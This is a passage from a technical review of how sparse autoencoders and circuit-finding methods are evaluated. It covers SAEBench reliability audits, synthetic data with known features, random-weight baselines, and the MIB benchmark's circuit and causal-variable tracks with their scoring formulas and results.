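Researchers mostly compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore also trained four Matryoshka variants that differ only in how many nested sizes each training step uses, with three seeds per variant. For each of 34 scores, he split the variation into differences between variants, between training runs of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, the variants almost never accounted for more than 20% of the variation, so he treated any larger share as a real signal.

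Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Four of those are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL's combined score. On sparse probing with k = 1, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. On sae-probes with k = 1, the variant accounted for 27% and the seed for 8%.

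This limits what the table of reliable gaps can show. The 0.004 gap for sae-probes accounts for randomness in the test but not in training, so it is enough to show that one trained SAE scores higher than another. To show that one design is better, a researcher has to train each design several times. On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. Chanin offers this only as an illustration, because three different winners would occur about 38% of the time if the winners were drawn at random.

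The four variants may be about equally good, in which case a sound test shouldn't separate them. They do differ at least in reconstruction error, since their order by that measure was the same for all three seeds, but it is unknown whether they differ in anything a user would care about.

Chanin also compared how different tests rank the SAEs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Some disagreement is expected because Karvonen and colleagues chose the tests to measure different qualities. Disagreement within a single test is harder to excuse, and on the similar SAEs, the sparse probing rankings for k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs, one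 swap in the ranking changes the correlation a lot, so the averages are more informative than any single pair.

### Data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a program that makes artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check a sparse autoencoder's features against the correct ones. Each known feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. That space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, so the features overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition and believe that features in language models overlap in the same way.

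To make one activation, the program first decides which features are active. The commonest feature is active on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%, and some tend to occur together. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Within a tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of several siblings can be active at a time. This imitates the way a golden retriever has to be a dog and can't also be a poodle. Each active feature $i$ then gets a random strength $c_i$, which the program scales with the strength of its parent. Finally, the program adds everything up:

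$$a = \sum_{i} c_i\, d_i + b ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. On average, 34 features are active. The SAE receives only $a$ and has to work out the directions.

Because the directions are known, two scores can directly measure what SAEBench has to approximate. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the pairs' cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. It is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the feature is, and both false alarms and misses lower it.

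The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, Matryoshka scored best, with an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. Kantamneni and colleagues had found the same kind of gap on real models.

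Matryoshka also led on MCC despite poor reconstruction, which matches its results on SAEBench. Its lead held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso separately changed the depth of the family trees and how strongly features occur together. These checks matter because Matryoshka was designed for such trees, so the data might seem to favour it.

The most instructive failure was matching pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When the team reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its match with the true features got worse. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to copy the activation. On real activations, nobody could have seen this, and anyone who judged SAEs by reconstruction would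 have considered the design an improvement.

### Checking the tests against the right answer

For the audit, Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, and a TPP task uses four sibling features from one tree in place of four professions. He ran the tests on 35 SAEs, five designs at seven levels of sparsity each, and calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and MCC. A good test's scores should correlate strongly with MCC on features common enough for the SAE to have learned. As a control, he also used rarer features that the SAE had no room for, where a good test should show no correlation.

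| Test | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does fairly well, but its scores saturate. With k = 16, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

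With 10 latents removed, TPP scores were unrelated to quality. With more removed, the scores correlated with quality, but the correlation was stronger for features the SAE hadn't learned, so the test is probably measuring something other than quality.

SCR with 500 latents removed ranked better SAEs lower. Scores also fell during training in this setting, and together these results are strong evidence against using it. With 10 latents removed, the correlation was 0.65, about as good as that of sparse probing. But Chanin also scored an ideal SAE whose latents are exactly the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted concept, so removing nine more can only do damage. When he changed the artificial data, for example by making features active more often, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged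 from 0.90 to −0.10. The correlations on the changed data are rough because each comes from only five SAEs.

Chanin advises against both SCR and TPP. The advice seems right for TPP, and for SCR when the code removes many latents. The evidence on SCR is more mixed when the code removes few latents, though a researcher who has sae-probes has little reason to rely on SCR. Two of Matryoshka's wins on SAEBench were on these tests, but its good results on RAVEL and sparse probing remain, and the artificial data add some independent support.

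The artificial data can't be used to check RAVEL, which needs a real language model, or automated interpretation, which needs real text. No one knows how closely the data resemble a language model's activations, since the number of features, their overlap and the shape of the trees are all guesses. Chanin helped to create both the artificial data and the audit, so a check with somebody else's artificial data would be useful.

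### SAEs with random parts

Three months before the audit, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how well an SAE can score if part of it never learns anything.

They first created artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20, so they could have found every feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The task was therefore solvable, but good reconstruction did not show which SAEs had found the features.

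Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on the data from SynthSAEBench. TopK again performed best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test TopK, ranked Matryoshka first. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Until someone reconciles the results, it is hard to say which design best recovers known features.

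The better-known part of the paper concerns real activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions with a handicap in either the encoder (which sets when latents are active) or the decoder (which holds their directions):

- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The decoder directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.
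- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder directions are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The headline comparison is that these baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. These numbers don't all belong to the same baseline, however. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds, look less dramatic:

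| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing with k = 1 but does much worse on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on RAVEL but does much worse on probing with k = 5, and no baseline does as well as the trained SAE on every metric. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so most of these results don't show a match. The gaps are still smaller than one would hope between a working SAE and a deliberately constrained one.

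Some of the RAVEL comparisons are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so the baselines there matched a trained SAE that had more or less failed the test.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most interesting of the three and the most open to dispute. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions starting close enough to a given feature to reach it is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that it scores well without meaningful directions. But a latent could still point partly at a real feature, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Their test with a tighter limit of 0.95, which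 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature, is better evidence for their claim than the calculation. Under that limit, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for probing with k = 1 fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

Chanin also tested a random SAE and got a very different result. His control came far below the trained SAE on every test:

| Test | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
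|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.291 |

The main reason is that the encoder and decoder in Chanin's control were both random. He only set a common threshold to match the L0 of the real SAE. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines keeps either a trained encoder or a trained decoder, which can make up for the other half. On RAVEL, for instance, a trained decoder can still turn randomly chosen latents into a usable activation, while a random decoder produces noise.

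Sparse probing and automated interpretation don't use the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE among its latents, which left both scores unchanged. The two versions with a frozen decoder still have a fully trained encoder, so it isn't surprising that they do well on these tests. The frozen encoder is the fair counterpart to Chanin's control, and the two results nearly match at k = 5. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scores 0.73 against 0.85 for the trained SAE, and Chanin's control scores 0.74 against 0.86. The SAEs and datasets differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of k. Korznikov and colleagues' headline result uses k = 1, at which trained SAEs score lower and the noise is greater.

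Both papers also show that a random SAE can score high, with 0.74 possible on a probing test. A reader who considers that score mediocre may therefore be overrating the SAE. There are tens of thousands of latents to choose from, so a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can also keep the method intact and randomise the network it is supposed to explain, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

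The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The team fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for a link between its activations and whether the review was positive. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The team acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe result is harder to dismiss, because the activations of a model with random weights still carry information about the input words, so a probe can pick up on words like "awful". The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on randomly initialised language models and found latents that looked interpretable.

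SAEBench is open to the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon fMRI study. Someone who compares two equally good SAEs on 34 scores, testing each difference at the 95% confidence level, should expect one or two to look statistically significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null hypothesis. A researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If the trained network scores higher than all the copies, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Instead of randomising the whole network, a researcher can reset a single block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained version of the network.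 Each choice tests a different claim.

Karvonen and colleagues had made this kind of comparison with Pythia-1B, but they used only one random network, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.5. The paper argues that its tests take little compute because most methods need no retraining, but SAEs are an exception, since each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report that training an SAE takes about 12 hours on a single graphics card, so training 20 one after another would take about ten days.

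Beating a random network is also a low bar, as the paper says itself. Its deeper worry is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. It describes an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if somebody changed a certain activation. The error of the explanation is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

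where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are and the average runs over the questions the researcher cares about. If only one explanation has the lowest error, the problem is *identifiable*. If many do, no amount of data on the same questions will decide between them, and a researcher should report the whole set instead of whichever one the method happened to return.

A high score can't show that an SAE's features are the right ones if different features would score just as well. SAEs appear to have this problem. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that two training runs of the same SAE with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. Chanin exempts exploratory work from the paper's requirements, because that work aims to find hypotheses, not test them.

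### The case for continuing

Several of the people who found these faults build SAEs themselves, and they don't conclude that researchers should abandon SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues, who had earlier proposed an SAE design, describe their results as a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on SAEs. They consider the defence that a group of latents might represent a concept even if no single latent represents it correctly. The k = 5 probing test partly checks this, and the best baseline trailed the trained SAE by 3–8% on it. In their view, that gap is too small to support the defence, and people who label or steer with one latent at a time need the individual latents to be meaningful anyway.

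Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a more positive argument. SAEs fall short on SynthSAEBench even though every feature in it is a direction. These failures therefore can't be blamed on real features not being directions, a common explanation for why SAEs disappoint on language models. The fault must lie in the SAEs' design or training, which researchers can work on, and artificial data let them test a new idea in about 20 minutes. This is a good argument for more research on SAEs, but it is not very reassuring for anyone who wants to use them now, since a method that misses features under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better on a real model.

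Chanin thinks the tests can be repaired too, and sae-probes is his main evidence. On the four very different SAEs, the spread in sae-probes scores between SAEs was 5 to 7 times the jitter between snapshots. The ratio was 3 to 4 for the original sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretation. He recommends using more datasets, and more varied ones, for the other tests, along with more reliable probes and a fixed set of latents instead of a new random sample each time. Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone proposing a new design to train the three frozen baselines alongside it on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and to report the gap on each test separately.

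## How does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compare methods?

SAEBench can score only SAEs, but researchers have many other tools for finding out how a model performs a task. Until 2025, their inventors mostly tested them on one or two tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with two tracks, each with a public leaderboard. The circuit localization track scores methods for finding circuits. The causal variable localization track scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

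### Tasks, models and contrasting inputs

Two of the tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, were already widely studied. Mueller and colleagues worried that researchers who kept using the same tasks might develop methods that work well only on those tasks, so they added two that had rarely been studied. One is a set of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four colours to choose from. The other is ARC, a set of grade-school science questions divided into Easy and Challenge sets. The causal variable track also uses questions about cities from RAVEL, as SAEBench does.

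The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Looking for the mechanism behind a task is of little use if the model can't do the task, so the benchmark uses GPT-2 small, which got only 6% of the colour questions right, only for IOI. The circuit track has 11 combinations of model and task.

On IOI, GPT-2 small produced the right name 92% of the time when it could output any token, and 100% of the time when the comparison included only the two names. For Llama, the figures were 71% and 100%. This supports the suspicion that earlier papers reported conflicting IOI accuracies at least partly because they defined success differently.

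MIB relies on counterfactual interventions throughout and fixes the contrasting input for every example. In the circuit track, the contrasting input for the sentence about Mary and John replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as Bob, which removes the repetition and changes nothing else. The choice of contrasting input largely defines the task. If a random name replaced one of the original two, for instance, the experiment would measure how the model chooses between the right name and a random one. Two teams that use different contrasting inputs may therefore be studying different circuits without realising it.

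Each task has training examples for finding circuits, validation examples for tuning, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set for the leaderboard. IOI has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 examples in each test set, while the colour questions have 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test sets. MIB is closer to Donoho's classic challenge than SAEBench is, because competitors upload their circuits and the organisers' system scores them on the private examples.

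### From one circuit to a score for a method

The basic measure is again faithfulness, but in a different form from the one Wang and colleagues used:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $N$ is the whole network and $C$ is the circuit. To get $m(C)$, the code runs the model with everything outside the circuit set to its value on the contrasting input. For $m(\varnothing)$, the empty circuit, it does this to every component. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit. Ablating every component lowers the difference by 3, and the circuit restores 2 of that 3, so $f$ is 0.67. A plain ratio of 3 to 4 would give 0.75, because it includes the difference of 1 that remains without the circuit.

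A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the whole model. But $f$ can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely can favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

A value above 1 is good if the researcher wants to find the components that help the model do the task. Other researchers want to explain everything the model does on the task, including the components that hurt its performance, so for them 1.4 is as bad as 0.6. Mueller and colleagues observe that papers often mixed the two aims, for example by searching for both helpful and harmful components and then rewarding only high performance. They therefore replaced the single score with two.

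Both new scores also avoid an arbitrary choice of circuit size. A method usually ranks all the connections by importance, and researchers decide how many to keep. MIB scores the method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots $f$ against the proportion kept, $k$. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1:

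$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. Here are two invented methods with only five sizes each:

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, faithfulness | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.29 |
| Method B, faithfulness | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

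The approximate area is the sum of each interval's width times the average height at its two ends. For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.19. Its CMD uses the distances from 1, which are 1, 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.29. Method A scores better than method B on CPR because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Method B keeps those components, so it scores better on CMD.

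The area weights all circuit sizes equally, so half of the range lies above $k = 0.5$, and circuits with less than 1% of the connections cover less than 1% of it. Suppose one method's circuits become fully faithful at 1% of the connections and another's at 5%, and each recovers nothing at the next smaller size. Their CMD scores would differ by only about 0.03, even though the fivefold difference in size would matter a good deal to a person who has to read the circuit.

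Size itself needs a definition, because some methods choose whole components and others choose connections. MIB treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs (the part of each layer that processes every position separately), and an edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. Including a node counts as including all the edges that leave it. If a method keeps only some of the numbers in a node's output, each edge counts in proportion:

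$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of numbers in the output of node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of numbers that the circuit keeps. If a head has 100 outgoing edges (invented again) and the circuit keeps 192 of the 768 numbers in its output, the head costs 25 edges. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives $k$.

### How the methods find circuits

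The most direct method is activation patching of single edges. For each edge in turn, it replaces the value the edge carries with its value on the contrasting input, leaves everything else intact and records how far $m$ falls. The effects are exact, but the number of runs grows with the number of edges, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week.

*Attribution patching* estimates the same effects from slopes. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimated drop in $m$ is

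$$(a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the output of $u$ on the original and the contrasting input, and the derivative says how fast $m$ changes with the input of $v$. Since one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all edges at once, the cost no longer grows with the number of edges.

The estimate goes wrong when the relationship between $m$ and the activation isn't a straight line. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. Patching the activation from 2 to 0 lowers $m$ by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. The version with *integrated gradients* averages the slope at several points between the original and contrasting values. Here the average slope over the whole path is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct drop of 1.

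MIB includes two variants, both with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two inputs at the very start of the network and lets the model compute all later activations from the blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations at each layer separately, so it needs more runs the more layers a model has. (EAP stands for edge attribution patching.)

*Mask learning* evaluates many edges together. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the version in MIB, learns a probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. Training keeps the output close to the intact model's while a penalty lowers the probabilities, so only edges needed to reproduce that output should keep high values. For the larger models, UGS needed more memory than an 80 GB graphics card has.

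Information flow routes (IFR) keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input, without any intervention. The benchmark also includes a control that gives every edge a random importance score.

All the methods except IFR then build circuits by keeping the edges or nodes with the best scores. For CPR, these are the ones with the highest positive scores, and for CMD, the ones with the largest absolute scores. IFR instead adds edges step by step, starting from the output.

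### What the circuit baselines scored

These are the results on the public test sets for methods that use counterfactual interventions, along with IFR and the random control:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | Qwen, IOI: CMD | Llama, ARC Challenge: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | – |
| Attribution patching, edges (EAP) | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
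| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Mask learning (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | – |

The random scores of 0.75 and 0.25 are what one would get if a circuit with half of the edges still recovered nothing and $f$ reached 1 only for the complete model. Picking edges at random is apparently useless even in very large circuits. A method gets a CMD of 0.03 if faithfulness rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 6% of the edges and then stays there.

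The CPR of 1.85 and the CMD of 0.03 belong to different circuits, because the team selected edges differently for each score. The same circuits could not produce both, since if $f$ averages 1.85, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85. The circuits behind the CPR figure leave out the parts that oppose the right answer and favor it nearly twice as strongly as GPT-2 does. On Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs reached a CPR of 3.20 on IOI. CPR has no upper limit, so nobody knows how good 3.20 is. The leaderboard compresses every score to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging so that no single column dominates.

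EAP-IG-inputs had the best overall results on both CMD and CPR. EAP-IG-activations and UGS came close on CMD but less so on CPR, which makes sense for UGS because its training rewards behaving like the model. Node-level methods did badly on most tasks because each node uses up so many edges. On the colour questions, however, node-level integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method for both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87).

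Attribution patching generally did worse when the replacement values were averages or learned constants instead of values from contrasting inputs. On IOI in GPT-2, for example, CMD worsened from 0.03 to about 0.3. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because MIB scores every circuit with contrasting inputs, which gives an advantage to methods that also use them to search for circuits.

Exact edge patching was the best method on IOI in GPT-2, but on the same task in Qwen it did worse than the approximation meant to imitate it, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.15. One likely reason is that the team used fewer examples for the exact method because it is so slow. Another is that its measurements are exact only for removing one edge at a time. If two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other, as GPT-2's name movers and their backups can, removing either one alone changes little.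 Both edges therefore get low scores, even though a circuit that lacks both fails.

That second reason also applies to attribution patching, so it can't by itself explain why the approximation performed better. EAP-IG-inputs may be less affected because it measures slopes with the whole input partway to the contrasting one, which also partly disables the backup components. This is a guess, though, and mask learning, which considers edges jointly by design, wasn't the best method.

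CMD scores on the private test sets mostly agree with the public ones, but several CPR scores are much lower. On ARC Challenge in Llama, four edge-level attribution methods had a CPR of 0.63–0.98 on the public questions and 0.26–0.31 on the private ones, barely above the random control, while their CMD hardly changed. The CPR of EAP-IG-activations also fell from 0.71 to 0.27 on ARC Easy in Llama, and that of EAP-IG-inputs from 1.64 to 1.05 on the colour questions in Gemma. It is unclear whether these circuits perform worse on new questions or the private table contains errors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition run on MIB, gives higher private scores in all these cases, but its CPR figures for these methods are identical to MIB's public ones, so they don't show which explanation is right.

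### A model with a known circuit

CPR and CMD do not measure whether a method found the right edges, because checking that requires knowing the circuit in advance. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose circuits they chose themselves.

The researchers begin with an algorithm and decide which component of the network should carry out each step. During training, they copy a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and penalise the network if its output differs from the algorithm's. This pushes each chosen component to carry out its assigned step. They also swap activations in components that were not assigned a step and penalise any effect on the output, so that the network can't rely on those components to compute its answer. An ordinary training loss trains the network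 to solve the task.

Mueller and colleagues used this procedure to make MIB's fifth model, which performs IOI with a simplified version of the known circuit. The model has six layers of four heads each and activations of 64 numbers, and training it took 70 hours on one high-end graphics card. Because the correct edges are known, the team could score methods with a standard measure called AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

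| Method | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 |
| Mask learning (UGS) | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting inputs | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

This ranking differs noticeably from the ranking by CMD. EAP-IG-inputs was the best method overall on the ordinary models, but here it only ties with IFR, which did far worse on IOI in GPT-2. Attribution patching with average values also did poorly on IOI in GPT-2, but it is second among these methods here. The gaps may be partly noise. The random control averaged 0.44 over three draws when it should be near 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

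Noise is a less convincing explanation for exact patching's score. Too few examples should pull the score towards 0.5, whereas 0.28 means exact patching tended to rank the true edges below the others. Attribution patching at the node level scored 0.30, so the cause may be systematic.

Results from one small network with a simplified circuit are weak evidence for or against a method. Its makers also trained everything outside the circuit to have no effect, which isn't guaranteed in real models. Still, this network is the only part of the circuit track where a method can be shown to be wrong about an edge.

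### Finding where a model stores a variable

The second track tests for the kind of alignment that InterpBench trains into a network. Researchers write a small algorithm for the task, called a high-level causal model, and claim that one of its variables corresponds to certain features in a hidden vector of the language model. An *interchange intervention* tests this claim by replacing the variable's value in the algorithm, and the corresponding features in the language model, with the values they take on another input.

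The addition task uses the algorithm taught in school, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Using that 0 as the carry in 17 + 25 changes the algorithm's answer to 32. To make the same swap in the language model, the code runs the model on both sums and copies the features that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the model then outputs "32", it matches the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the two match.

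For the multiple-choice tasks, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original question has options A to D with the correct answer last, and the contrasting question has options E, Z, F and L with the correct answer third. Copying the position from the contrasting question into the original should make the model answer "C", while copying the letter should make it answer "F". A method that can't separate the two variables will fail at least one of these tests.

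MIB compares ways of dividing a hidden vector into features:

- **Whole vector:** The code copies everything, without any attempt to separate variables.
- **Masks over plain dimensions:** Training selects some of the numbers in the vector as they are and copies only those.
- **Masks over principal components:** The procedure is the same, but the features are directions along which the activations vary most.
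- **Masks over SAE latents:** The features are the latents of public SAEs for Gemma and Llama.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS):** The method learns its own set of perpendicular directions, which it trains so that swapping them has the effect the algorithm predicts.

All the masks learn from the causal model which features to pick, but only DAS also uses it to construct the features. In effect DAS rotates the vector, swaps the first few coordinates and rotates it back. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

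| Method | Answer position, colour questions (Gemma) | Answer position, ARC Easy (Llama) | Continent of a city (Gemma) | Carried 1 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Mask, plain dimensions | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Mask, principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Mask, SAE latents | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
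| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

The averages are more informative than the best-layer scores. For the answer letter, copying the whole vector scores up to 100%, but this is inevitable because the vector at the last token of the last layer determines the answer.

DAS averaged higher than masks over plain dimensions for every variable except the carry in Gemma, where every method failed. DAS is trained to maximise the quantity that the benchmark measures, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for the other methods rather than a fair competitor.

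The comparison between SAE latents and plain dimensions is more damaging, because both use the same kind of mask. Averaged over layers, SAE latents did worse in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 points, even though SAEs are meant to provide better units than the raw numbers in an activation. Mueller and colleagues call SAE latents the worst option apart from the whole vector. This is slightly too harsh, because SAE latents beat principal components by 1–3 points in all six comparisons on the questions about cities. On the benchmark's web page, Mueller and colleagues also note that SAE performance varies a great deal, sometimes approaching the best methods and sometimes the worst.

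Part of the gap may come from how the code handles SAE reconstruction error. An SAE can't reproduce an activation perfectly, so after each swap the code adds back the part the SAE missed, taken from the original input. Any information about the answer position in that part isn't swapped, whichever latents the mask selects. That would count as a fault of the SAEs, since they failed to capture the information. But the result concerns particular public SAEs, and MIB didn't include the Matryoshka design that did well on SAEBench's version of RAVEL.

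### When the variable may not be there

The results for the carry show how easily an interchange test can mislead. Half of the test pairs differ only in the carry, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should turn 92 into 82. On these pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama. But copying the answer's tens digit, or the whole answer, also turns 92 into 82. Random pairs give different results for these cases. With 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, copying the carry gives 32, whereas copying the tens digit of 77 gives 72. On random pairs, Mueller and colleagues report a "total failure".

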